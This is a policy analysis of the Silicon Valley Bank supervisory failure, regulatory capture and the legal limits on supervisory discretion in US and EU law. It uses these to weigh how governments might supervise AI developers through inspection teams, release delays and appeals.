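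SVB put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds while interest rates were low. Such bonds lose value when rates rise, because new bonds pay more. On average, SVB's bonds lost roughly 6 per cent of their value for each percentage point that long-term rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth $15.2 billion less than its accounts showed, almost as much as the bank's $15.5 billion of capital. The rules let SVB leave these losses out of its capital ratios unless it sold the bonds, so the ratios stayed well above the legal minimum.

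On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed the bank.

Supervisors had criticized SVB's risk management for years, as the Federal Reserve and its inspector general both recount.

| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
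|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Volatile deposits from a few kinds of customer, and weak management of that risk | Told the bank to fix the problem, but graded liquidity 1 and management 2 |
| February 2021 | Serious weaknesses in information technology | Planned an informal agreement and considered a 3 for management, then dropped both |
| November 2021 | Weak liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plans | Issued six findings, but postponed any downgrade |
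| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk management programme and internal audit | Issued three urgent findings |
| August 2022 | Poor governance and risk management overall | Cut the management and composite grades to 3, and liquidity to 2 |
| November 2022 | An unreliable model of interest-rate risk | Planned to cut the market-risk grade to 3 in early 2023 |

When Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed, supervisors had not yet issued the last downgrade, and the informal agreement they had planned in August was still a draft. SVB had 31 open findings, three times the average for similar banks, according to RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

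Supervisors correctly graded SVB's management a 3 seven months before the run. But the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* shows that they had given management a 2 for 2018, 2019 and 2020 while repeating their criticisms in writing. The 3 also had little effect. SVB lost its "well managed" status, which restricted new acquisitions but did nothing about its bonds or deposits.

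Under the rating rules in force since January 2026, SVB's parent company could have kept its "well managed" status, because its only failing grade was a Deficient-1 for governance. The bank's own grades of 3 would still have led to restrictions.

### Watching the process and missing the danger

The two teams that supervised SVB made opposite mistakes. The regional team, which supervised the bank until mid-2021, let good financial results outweigh weak management. The large-bank team that replaced it studied management closely and looked too little at the finances. Its six liquidity findings concerned matters such as stress test design and the quality of plans, while the bank's ability to meet withdrawals was getting worse.

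In June 2022, surveillance staff in Washington named SVB as one of the banks with the largest unrecognized losses on bonds. In their letter to the bank two months later, the supervisors still described its large holdings of cash and bonds as reducing its risk. The government was certain to repay the bonds, but SVB might have to sell them early at a loss. The supervisors never carried out a full review of SVB's interest-rate risk, though they had scheduled one for May 2023.

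SVB also made its risks look smaller than they were. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the bank had breached its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, and it changed the assumptions in its models instead of reducing the risk. Tarullo considers this about as clear a warning as a supervisor could get. When the bank failed an internal liquidity test in July 2022, its managers called the shortfall "operational", and supervisors appear to have accepted that explanation.

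In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents the largest American banks, argued that supervisors needed better direction more than extra toughness, and compared their work to management consulting. He was right that they had neglected finances, but their attention to management was worthwhile. Silicon Valley Bank removed its protection against rising interest rates in 2022 and had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed. A competent board would probably have questioned both.

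Some apparent leniency came from a lack of time and experience. The regional examiners mostly knew smaller banks, and the hours they spent on SVB fell between 2018 and 2020 while it doubled in size. A planning model recommended 4,870 hours for 2019, with only 50 for liquidity. Supervisors could and did exceed these figures, but one called them "a detrimental handcuff". Like the inspectors at Davis-Besse, the examiners saw important signs but didn't understand what they meant.

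### Why supervisors waited

The new team had discussed lowering SVB's management rating in the autumn of 2021 but waited until the following August, partly because the old team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier and officials wanted more evidence before reversing that rating. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* criticize a search for consensus that kept supervisors gathering evidence when they should have acted.

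Supervisors also told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that after 2018 senior officials had begun to expect more proof and less burden on banks. No written policy required this, but staff said the change discouraged them from acting. In 2021 they dropped the planned agreement on information technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

The law firm Davis Polk (2023) pointed out that the inspector general did not list this change of culture among the main causes. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the internal review took less than seven weeks and that a longer one might reach different conclusions. Michael Barr, who led the review, had an interest in blaming his predecessor's policies. But the inspector general also heard from a Board official who had taken a 2018 law as a message to supervise smaller banks less intensively, so the staff's account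 is plausible.

### The problem of hindsight

Tarullo is critical of SVB's supervisors but warns against reading too much into the case. The public sees inside supervision only when a bank fails, so it never learns how many failures supervisors prevented. Hindsight makes a hard but reasonable decision look foolish. The people who review a failure also choose which facts to include, and may want to protect particular colleagues.

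These objections are weaker for late 2022 than for 2021, when supervisors would have had to foresee an unusually steep rise in interest rates. By the end of September 2022, SVB's unrecognized losses exceeded its capital, so supervisors didn't need a forecast to send the downgrade they discussed in November. Still, sending it then might not have saved the bank, because the bonds had already lost so much value. To save it, supervisors would probably have had to act before rates rose.

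### Jobs and shared beliefs

The simplest theory of capture is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them. Tarullo doubts that this explains much in banking, since a bank has more use for a rigorous analyst than for a pliable one. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi tested the theory in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), using the published career histories of American bank regulators. If leniency won regulators jobs, more of them should have left for private firms when enforcement was weak, but more left when it was intense. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi suggest that banks hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth more when enforcement is strict.

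That study measured overall movements of staff, so it could miss examiners who favoured particular banks. Studies that followed individuals in other fields have found such favours. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit-rating analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers.

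Bank examiners may have less opportunity for such favours, because colleagues discuss a grade before the agency issues it. The study of alternating state and federal examiners found no support for the idea that job prospects made state examiners more lenient. A better test would compare the grades examiners gave to banks that later hired them with the grades other examiners gave the same banks. The temptation could be stronger in an industry such as AI, where firms pay far more than a government agency can.

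SVB's chief executive sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised his bank. The rules barred him from taking part in supervision, and the inspector general heard of no case in which he influenced it. When SVB's grades fell, officials considered removing him from the board but decided against it, partly because his departure might have revealed the confidential downgrade.

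Capture can also work through beliefs. James Kwak, a law professor, argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. An official influenced this way may sincerely believe she is serving the public. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study its failures before the financial crisis. Staff told him that there was too much deference to banks and that people were afraid to speak up. One said capture had set in within the first three weeks on the job.

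Beim's interviews are useful evidence of how supervisors experienced their work, but they can't show how often deference changed a decision. The effect of deference is hard to isolate at SVB, for example, where managers and supervisors both seem to have assumed that loyalty would keep depositors at the bank. The supervisors may have picked up this belief from the managers. But most uninsured depositors were also unconcerned until the final week, even though their own money was at stake.

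### Forbearance and politics

Forbearance is a supervisor's choice not to act on a problem when she could. The economist Edward Kane made it central to his account of the 1980s savings and loan crisis, when American regulators left insolvent lenders open while their losses grew. Closing a lender would have exposed the regulators' own mistakes and hurt their chances of a well-paid job. Suppose closing a lender today would cost the public 100, and closing it in two years would cost 150. An official who leaves in 18 months can avoid the embarrassment by waiting, and the public pays the extra 50 after she has left.

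Tarullo accepts part of this account but points out that it treats agency heads and ordinary supervisors alike. Agency heads knew when their terms would end, but many supervisors had no plans to leave and no power to close a lender. Congress also pressed officials to keep lenders open. Forbearance explains delay at a failing bank better than it explains a generous grade for a bank that looks healthy, as SVB did in 2021.

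Tarullo also thinks that supervisors did not delay closures during the 2008 crisis, but Correia and colleagues' evidence on smaller banks in that crisis suggests that they did. Banks that happened to get stricter supervision failed more often and sooner, so Correia and colleagues infer that lenient supervisors had let some weak banks stay open. Congress has tried to discourage delay by requiring an inspector general to investigate every failure that costs the insurance fund a large sum. This gives supervisors some reason to fear criticism for leniency, though only if the bank fails.

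Politics can encourage leniency long before a crisis, because most people and businesses want credit now and think little about a crisis that may be years away. In January 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property. At a hearing that September, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm economic growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans.

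Supervisors' resources often follow the same political mood. Between 2016 and 2022 the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent while the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3 per cent. But politics can't be the whole explanation, because supervisors also graded banks unusually leniently during the 2008 crisis, when the public had good reason to worry about banks.

Independence is meant to protect supervisors from this pressure. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from firing the heads of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to apply to the FDIC and the OCC, but probably not to the Federal Reserve. Supervisors at agencies that lose this protection will find it harder to stay strict when a president wants more lending.

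### Complaints come from one side

A bank that considers a supervisor too strict can complain to her bosses or to a friendly member of Congress. When she is too lenient, the bank has no reason to complain and the public doesn't know about it. Tarullo contrasts this with pollution and workplace safety, where neighbours and workers can often see the harm themselves.

Suppose a supervisor makes ten decisions that are too strict and ten that are too lenient. If her bosses hear about eight of the strict ones and only one of the lenient ones, they will conclude that she is too strict and tell her to be more lenient. This can happen even if nobody is corrupt or shares the bank's views.

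SVB shows how little even insiders may see. Federal Reserve Board staff in Washington rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision programmes "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022. In 2022 they praised the "superior ability" of the team supervising SVB. These staff also helped to decide banks' grades, so they were partly assessing their own work.

Outside analysts could see SVB's bond losses in its published accounts. But unlike people who live beside a polluted river, they had no particular reason to press the regulator to act.

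### How a list of priorities replaces judgment

Tarullo's most original argument is that attempts to make supervisors more accountable can destroy the judgment that justifies having them:

1. Agency leaders can't watch what supervisors do each day, so they set priorities. They often have good reasons for their choices, since they see data from the whole industry.
2. Leaders keep adding new worries to the old ones, and the priorities become a checklist.
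3. A supervisor's promotion and bonus depend on her standing with these leaders. A bank may also start ignoring her if it learns that her own agency doesn't support her.
4. She therefore covers every item thoroughly. This takes up her time, and it protects her if the bank later fails for some other reason.
5. She stops looking for dangers that are not on the list, although finding them was the main reason for giving her discretion.

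The multitask problem recurs inside the agency, where the supervisor is the worker and the checklist is the measured task. This can happen even under strict leaders, who may produce longer checklists that leave even less time for anything else. The checklist can also make supervisors too demanding, because issuing a finding over a minor fault shows their bosses that they have covered the item.

Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether the fear of a bank failure outweighs the pressure to follow their leaders' priorities. They generally told him that failure is unlikely and distant, while the consequences of ignoring those priorities are immediate. Suppose a supervisor's bank has a 1 in 200 chance of failing on her watch, and a failure would do 100 units of damage to her career. The expected damage is 0.5 units. If raising a concern outside those priorities carries a 1 in 5 chance of a rebuff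 that does 5 units of damage, the expected damage from speaking up is 1 unit. Keeping quiet is better for her career, even if speaking up would certainly prevent the failure.

SVB's history, which Tarullo thinks supports this argument, fits it only in part. The 31 findings suggest that the team worked diligently through many subjects while the greatest danger, interest-rate risk, grew. But that risk was on the Federal Reserve's watch list by mid-2022 and among its "top risks" by the end of the year. The team proposed a detailed review of it, then gave priority to the serious problems it had found in governance and audit. Its mistake was to rank a known danger too low. The checklist argument better explains why supervisors miss dangers that nobody has identified, and there is little evidence for it beyond Tarullo's conversations.

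### Rotation and the knowledge it costs

Moving supervisors between firms limits the friendships and shared assumptions that grow over time, and makes private deals like those in Tirole's model harder to sustain. But if a new supervisor needs a year to understand a bank, she spends a third of a three-year posting learning, compared with a seventh of a seven-year posting.

SVB was given a new supervisory team because it had grown, not to prevent capture, but the handover shows both effects. Within months the new team found weaknesses at the bank, which the old team had rated satisfactory. However, the new team was not fully staffed until August 2022, more than a year after the transfer, and in that time SVB's assets grew from about $161 billion to $211 billion. The agency then lost much of the benefit of a fresh view by making the new team wait until it had enough evidence to overturn the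 old rating.

Agencies that rotate supervisors can lose less knowledge of the firm by staggering postings. In a team of three with overlapping three-year terms, one person leaves each year and two remain who know the firm. A new team should also be able to grade the firm from scratch, without having to prove that its predecessors were wrong.

### Other safeguards

**Cooling-off periods.** American law generally bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after she leaves her agency. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2022) studied a broader set of restrictions on later jobs, which apply to federal employees above a certain salary. They found unusually many salaries just below that level, which suggests that some officials gave up pay to avoid the restrictions. Such limits matter to the people they cover, but officials can sometimes avoid them.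 The limits may also deter able recruits, and they don't address shared beliefs or checklists.

Horizontal examinations, which compare banks with one another, can reveal a lenient supervisor as well as a weak bank, but they help only if someone acts on the results. At SVB, the comparison of liquidity across large banks began only in January 2023 and was unfinished when the bank failed. That month, a group that compared ratings across large banks had no concerns about the grades proposed for SVB, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. Surveillance staff had already identified SVB as an outlier through a simpler comparison of bond losses.

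The best evidence for having a second agency supervise a bank is that alternating state and federal examiners led banks to admit losses they had not disclosed. But the Federal Reserve and California's regulator examined SVB jointly and issued the same grades, so the bank did not get two independent opinions. The draft agreement also had to go through the San Francisco Fed, two divisions in Washington and the state. Two agencies are more useful if they form their views separately and either can act alone.

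**Peer review.** After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve created committees that bring together supervisors of the eight largest American banks with economists and market specialists. Supervisors can raise a half-formed worry there with less risk to their careers. Tarullo thinks the committees are better at finding hidden risks than ordinary supervision. But some participants told him the system had become rigid, and it would be too expensive to copy for thousands of banks. SVB's history suggests that peers should be able to raise an alarm, but that a supervisor shouldn't need everyone's agreement before she acts. Tarullo also sees some value in naming the officials who must decide on a supervisor's request for tougher action and giving them a deadline.

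Henderson and Tung proposed tying examiners' pay to the market price of a bundle of shares and debt in the bank they examine. Tarullo objects that prices can't reflect problems investors don't know about, that failures often come after an examiner has moved on, and that nobody can isolate one person's contribution. SVB reported record earnings in 2021, so its supervisors might well have earned bonuses while the danger was building.

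Paying for accuracy is more promising where somebody can check the answer. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported an experiment with private pollution auditors in Gujarat. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund, had other people repeat some of their readings, and later added a bonus for accuracy. The auditors made far fewer false reports of compliance, and the plants polluted less. The experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the other changes. Also, repeating an interview about a company's diligence gives a much less certain answer than taking a second pollution reading.

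Tarullo puts more hope in AI than in any of these safeguards. He suggests that an agency train a model on financial data and confidential supervisory files to flag possible dangers, and require supervisors to record how they dealt with each one. That requirement may matter more than the model, because the Federal Reserve's existing surveillance flagged SVB nine months before it failed, but the team supervising the bank did not change its plans.

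## Can wide discretion be reconciled with predictable law?

Wide discretion can mostly be reconciled with predictable law, provided that a supervisor's opinion has modest consequences and heavy penalties follow only from breaches the agency can prove. American and European courts let officials use a good deal of judgment about firms, but they are much less willing to uphold a large penalty under a standard the firm could not have understood in advance.

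Suppose an AI developer runs every required evaluation before a release. Its supervisor decides that the company's staff made too little effort to find failures nobody had listed, and she delays the release by two months. No rule specified how much searching was enough. An appeal would take longer than the delay, and the company would struggle to prove its effort to somebody who wasn't there. A competitor that did about as much searching, under a more relaxed supervisor, releases on time. The files are confidential, so the company can't find out why the two decisions differed.

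This falls well short of legal certainty, the requirement that firms can foresee what the law demands and what follows from a breach. It could also be abused. An official who dislikes a company's politics could call its safety work careless, and outsiders couldn't show that she was wrong because they can't verify the effort. Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, raised the general concern about bank supervision in 2020. Conti-Brown and Vanatta quote his view that supervision by discretion "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy".

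### Rules and standards

The obvious remedy is to write a rule, such as a minimum of 500 hours of outside testing, instead of a standard, such as a duty to search with reasonable care. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while officials or judges decide what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work to use, because every firm has to predict what an official will decide.

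Whether a rule or a standard is better depends largely on how often the same question comes up. Suppose a good testing rule costs 500 to write, and that under a standard the firm and its supervisor together spend 20 per release on deciding what is reasonable. The rule is cheaper once it covers more than 25 releases. A rule for thousands of banks making similar loans would recover its cost almost immediately. But five AI developers with four releases a year each would use the testing rule only 20 times in its first year. If new methods made the rule obsolete by the end of that year, the standard would have been cheaper.

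Kaplow treats the amount of detail as separate from the choice between a rule and a standard, though people often assume that rules are crude and standards are subtle. A rule can draw many fine distinctions, and an official applying a standard may look at only one or two facts. A crude rule is therefore a reason to write a better one, but nobody knows enough to do that for failures nobody has identified.

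Detailed rules also show firms exactly how to avoid them. Banks, for example, wrote credit lines for just under a year to avoid a rule that applied to longer ones. A supervisor applying a standard can judge such an arrangement by its effect. But firms can game standards too. If reasonable care depends on what care costs, and only the firm knows that, the firm can act as though care is expensive and hope the supervisor asks for less.

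People can understand what a broad standard requires of them, as Australia's trained nursing-home directors showed. AI developers and their supervisors do not yet have such shared training, so the complaint that a broad standard gives too little notice of what it requires would be strongest in the first few years.

### What American law allows

The US Constitution forbids the government to take liberty or property without due process, which includes fair notice of what the law prohibits. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside findings against Fox and ABC because the broadcasters had no fair notice, when their programmes aired, that brief swearing or nudity would count as indecent. Judges tolerate vaguer wording in business regulation than in criminal law, partly because a company can ask the regulator what the wording means, which supervision makes easy. A company that received a clear warning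 in March can hardly claim it lacked notice if it is penalised for the same conduct in June.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 adds two main protections. An agency must usually publish a proposal and consider comments before it binds firms with a general rule, and courts can overturn arbitrary final decisions. In *Can the Federal Reserve Be Split in Two?*, Tarullo (2025) notes that courts review the Federal Reserve's bank regulations and enforcement orders under this law, as they do those of the other banking agencies. But neither protection usually applies to guidance and informal advice, because they are not legally binding.

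Banks regard non-binding guidance as a loophole. A bank that ignores it may get a worse rating, so the bank treats it as law, even though the agency never published it for comment and a court probably won't review it. In 2018 the banking agencies issued a joint statement that guidance doesn't bind banks, and in 2021 they made that position a formal rule. This helps a bank that an examiner has criticized merely for departing from guidance, but it helps less if the examiner reaches the same criticism through her own judgment.

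Tarullo answers the banks by pointing out that Congress has required some supervisory functions that involve judging practices that break no rule, and has authorized others. On this view, discretion is part of the law. The legal scholar Jeremy Kress goes further and describes attempts to confine supervisors to rules as part of a "war on supervision".

Tarullo is right that Congress chose discretion, but that doesn't fully answer the complaint about notice. Because the law sets no target for safety, a bank can accept its examiner's authority and still not know what standard she is applying. The OCC and FDIC have partly addressed this problem for formal orders by defining "unsafe or unsound" practices. An AI law could avoid much of this dispute by stating the purpose of supervision, the factors supervisors must consider and the consequences they may impose based on an opinion.

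Careful drafting has mattered more since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what the words mean. Congress can still give an agency discretion, though judges decide the limits of that discretion. A court could choose its own meaning for "adequate" if a law required "adequate" safety work without saying more. But if the law authorized the agency to decide what was adequate in light of listed factors, the court would mainly check that the agency had kept to those factors and reasoned sensibly.

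Conti-Brown and Vanatta expect supervision to grow in importance as courts defer less to regulations. This is plausible, because a supervisor's opinion that a board ignores its risk manager is a judgment about facts and doesn't depend on interpreting a statute. But her influence also depends on the formal order she could eventually seek. If judges read the agency's powers narrowly, firms will have less reason to follow her informal advice.

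*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits heavy penalties more directly. The Securities and Exchange Commission had fined an investment manager for fraud through its in-house tribunal. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury because the fine was meant to punish and the charge resembled an old type of lawsuit. A fine for careless safety work might also require a jury, since it resembles a negligence claim, although a duty created specifically for AI could fall outside the ruling. A jury would be poorly placed to judge whether a week of searching had been thorough. The decision does not stop an agency from inspecting a firm more often, and it leaves the agency freer to order the firm to fix a problem than to fine it.

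These rulings make rewards legally safer than punishments. Courts generally give less protection to a firm that is denied an optional benefit, such as a faster review, than to one that loses something the law entitles it to. For a developer that depends on fast reviews, though, being denied one may do about as much harm as a punishment.

### Who can dismiss the supervisor's boss

Predictability also depends on whether the agency's leaders can resist political pressure. For 90 years, American law let Congress protect the heads of many agencies from dismissal over policy disagreements. In 2025, President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld his power to do so.

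The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to voters, so officials who use that power must answer to him. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority considered an agency to be using executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. A supervisor with authority to delay an AI release would almost certainly be using executive power by that definition. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reads the ruling as letting presidents dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will.

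The same day, the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to make an exception for the Federal Reserve. The president had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. The majority held that the president can fire a governor only for a substantial cause, after notice and a chance to respond. The majority based the exception on a long tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politics. Cook could stay while her case continued, but the justices did not decide whether the allegation was true or serious enough to justify firing her, and the president may try again.

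Congress could not protect AI supervision simply by placing it inside the Federal Reserve. In a footnote, the majority declined to suggest that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers only weakly connected to monetary policy. Even the Federal Reserve's existing bank supervision may not be entirely secure. Just Security's *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule* predicts that firms may challenge new Federal Reserve rules for having too little to do with monetary policy.

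Presidents can also influence supervision without firing anyone. A February 2025 executive order extended White House oversight to the Federal Reserve's supervision and regulation but exempted monetary policy. A month earlier Michael Barr had resigned as vice chair for supervision, 18 months before his term was due to end, to avoid a legal fight over his position. Tarullo argues that supervision and regulation can't really be separated from monetary policy, because a court would struggle to tell whether a president had fired a governor over bank rules or over interest rates.

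Presidential control arguably makes discretion more legitimate, because if a supervisor's judgment can't be written down or fully reviewed, voters should at least be able to replace the people responsible for it. This argument has some force for broad policy, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster progress, but it is much weaker for judging one company's work. A president could press for leniency towards a friendly developer or strictness towards a hostile one, and the agency's head could comply by calling one company's testing careful and the other's careless.

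The majority in *Cook* said that if any alleged misstep could justify removal, a governor would know it, and that would affect how she voted. The head of an AI agency with no protection from removal would presumably feel this pressure more strongly. Developers would notice too, and would put less trust in any promise that new leadership might void.

Congress can still require a quorum before a commission acts, or a vote large enough to need support from both parties. Either would make sudden favouritism harder, but would also slow down an agency that may need to respond within days. The justices did not settle how far the ruling affects lower-ranking officers and ordinary civil servants. If their job protections survive, the person who writes an assessment could have more security than the person who decides whether to act on it.

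### How European courts review judgment

The European Central Bank's position is more secure, because the EU treaties protect its independence and can be changed only if every member state agrees. Legal certainty is also a general principle of European law, so laws must be clear enough for people to foresee their effects, especially when those effects are unfavourable. The principle allows discretion but affects who can hold it and how they must use it.

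EU law limits who can hold wide discretion. In *Meroni*, a 1958 case about private bodies that ran a scheme for subsidizing scrap iron, the Court of Justice held that European institutions may delegate clearly defined executive powers, but not a wide freedom to make policy. The Court relaxed this limit somewhat in 2014, when it upheld the EU securities regulator's power to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) because legislation set conditions for using that power. A new EU agency with broad freedom to judge developers would still be open to legal challenge. The European Commission avoids that problem because it holds the AI Act's powers over general-purpose models itself.

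*ECB v Credit lyonnais* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, shows how judges review a supervisor's opinion. The dispute concerned the leverage ratio, a bank's capital divided by its total exposures. French banks had to pass part of certain savings deposits to a public fund, and those transfers counted as exposures to the fund. The law provided that supervisors "may permit" a bank to leave out exposures that met three conditions.

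The permission could raise a bank's ratio significantly. A bank with capital of 4 and exposures of 100, including 20 to the fund, would have a ratio of 4 per cent. Leaving out the 20 would raise it to 5 per cent.

Crédit Agricole applied in 2015 for its whole group, including Crédit Lyonnais. The European Central Bank refused, but a lower EU court annulled the refusal in 2018. According to A&O Shearman's *Litigation on prudential treatment of French regulated saving accounts*, six French banking groups won similar cases that year because the central bank had made a manifest error.

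Crédit Agricole applied again. The central bank sent it a draft decision, considered its comments and in 2019 let every company in the group except Crédit Lyonnais leave out all of these exposures. Crédit Lyonnais could leave out only 66 per cent. The bank in the example would have a ratio of about 4.6 per cent under the same limit. The central bank accepted that the risk was low, but savers could withdraw their money before the fund repaid Crédit Lyonnais, which might then have to sell assets quickly. Its exposures to the fund were also large and growing, and the group's mutual guarantee did not cover Crédit Lyonnais.

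The lower court annulled this decision too. It considered a rush of withdrawals unlikely, because the French state guaranteed the accounts and savers saw them as a safe place for money in a crisis. It also thought the central bank had relied on earlier bank runs involving a different kind of deposit.

The Court of Justice reversed that ruling in May 2023. The lower court had looked at the same features of the accounts as the central bank and wrongly substituted its own view of the risk, without showing that the bank's facts were wrong or incomplete. Judges may check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. They may also annul a decision for a manifest error or a misuse of power. Otherwise they must leave the assessment to the supervisor, who must in return examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially.

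This is a reasonable division of labour, and it partly answers the complaint about unequal treatment. Crédit Lyonnais did worse than its sister companies but received specific reasons that it could dispute. But eight years passed between the first application and the final judgment, which is far too slow for AI. By then legislators had settled the matter for later cases with a rule that, since June 2021, has let banks leave out exposures that meet the three conditions without asking permission.

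European judges are stricter about how a supervisor reaches a decision. A&O Shearman's *EU courts judgment sheds new light on how the ECB should apply* describes a case brought by the Austrian bank BAWAG. The lower court annulled a decision because the European Central Bank had wrongly believed it had to impose a charge, and so had never considered whether the charge was proportionate. European law can therefore require a supervisor to use her judgment as well as limit it.

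### Ways to bound discretion

A supervisor can give a firm a fair hearing without holding a trial. In *Cook*, the majority asked for an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. An agency could do the same for an AI developer by sending a two-page draft finding and allowing five working days for a reply. If a release is imminent, the supervisor could order a short pause and hear the company during it. Even this process would slow her down somewhat, and a company might use the draft to work out which of its employees had talked to her.

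Written reasons make it easier to spot a grudge or a mistake, and they help other supervisors treat similar firms alike. The reasons must describe what the agency actually did. Agence Europe's *General Court annuls Single Resolution Boards decision concerning 2021 contributions of seven* reports that judges annulled bank charges partly because the method in the written decision didn't match the one the agency had used. Requiring written reasons may discourage supervisors from acting on suspicions they can't yet put into words. An agency can limit this risk by requiring reasons only for findings with consequences, so that supervisors can still ask questions or look at another file on a hunch.

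Published examples most directly address the complaint about notice. An agency could describe a search it considered careful and one it considered careless, with enough detail to show why. Over time, such examples would make a standard nearly as predictable as a rule. But companies would copy the careful example whether or not it suited their models, and supervisors might hesitate to criticize any company that had. Because there are only a handful of developers, removing names would not hide which company an example described. The agency could use invented cases instead and replace them every year to discourage copying, although frequent changes would make the standard somewhat less predictable.

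An internal appeal is faster than a court case and can protect confidential information. American banking agencies have had to offer one since 1994. A firm may still hesitate to appeal against someone who will examine it again next year, so the agency should let it ask for a different examiner afterwards. The official hearing the appeal also needs the right standard of review. If she accepts only documents as evidence, supervisors will stop reporting what they learned from interviews. If she decides each case afresh, they will start guessing her views, much as the supervisor in Prendergast and Topel's model guessed his managers'. The European approach of checking the facts and reasoning without replacing a sensible opinion would preserve more of the supervisor's judgment, but it would also leave some wrong opinions uncorrected.

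The most useful safeguard is to keep the consequences of a supervisor's opinion small. Suppose searching thoroughly for safety problems costs a developer $3 million per release, and the supervisor judges correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the company is sure she will act on a bad finding, careful work pays once that finding costs it more than $5 million, perhaps through a delay of two or three weeks. But she would still wrongly delay a careful company after one release in five. With four releases a year and independent mistakes, the company would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one wrongful delay. It can tolerate such mistakes if each costs $5 million, but not if each costs $500 million.

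Large penalties would then apply only to acts the agency can prove, such as lying to a supervisor, destroying test records or disobeying a written order. Written orders connect the supervisor's judgment to these penalties. A supervisor who thinks a search was careless can order the company in writing to repeat a specific part of it by a specific date. The company then knows what it must do, and a court can tell whether it complied.

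This arrangement gives up the most flexibility where the danger is greatest. A company can be careless until someone notices and still face only a short delay, even though its first careless release could cause a disaster. Modest consequences also motivate only modest effort. If careful work cost $100 million, a bad finding would have to cost the company more than $167 million to make that work worthwhile, and a company facing a loss that large would reasonably expect proof. An agency could keep an emergency power to stop a release on judgment alone, provided that a senior official signed the order and a court held a hearing within days. It would have to use the power rarely, because each use would bring back the unpredictability that the other safeguards are meant to reduce.

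## Who would supervise AI developers, and with what powers?

No government yet supervises AI developers as closely as examiners supervise a large bank. The European Commission comes nearest. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand records, test models and restrict their sale, but it can order changes only in response to a breach of the law or a serious risk. American state officials mostly read documents that the companies write, and British officials test the models that companies agree to share. In June 2026 the US government acted on its own judgment when it restricted two companies' models without publishing a standard or offering an appeal.

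Writers who want closer oversight disagree about who should inspect the companies. Some would send government officials, while others prefer an industry body or private evaluators.

### Government officials

Wills proposes a statute that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The developer would file regular reports on its work, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could ask for more information. At first, supervisors might only spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

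Under the ban, a company needs permission to operate, so it has a reason to answer supervisors' informal questions. The agency can withhold permission, or reward careful work with a faster decision. Wills would also let supervisors control the timing of releases so that safety-critical institutions can prepare for new capabilities. That could prevent harm, but a careful company might then wait as long as a careless one, which would weaken the reward for care.

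Bennett's version puts more weight on a dedicated team for each company. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, and teams of that size for five AI developers would total 75 to 100 people. The teams would first review how the company manages risk, then investigate further if something looked wrong, for example by trying to reproduce a surprising safety result. Bennett expects them to read records of the models' written reasoning but to have little need for the training algorithms, which are commercially sensitive. For security reasons, they might have to do any close inspection of a model at the company's offices.

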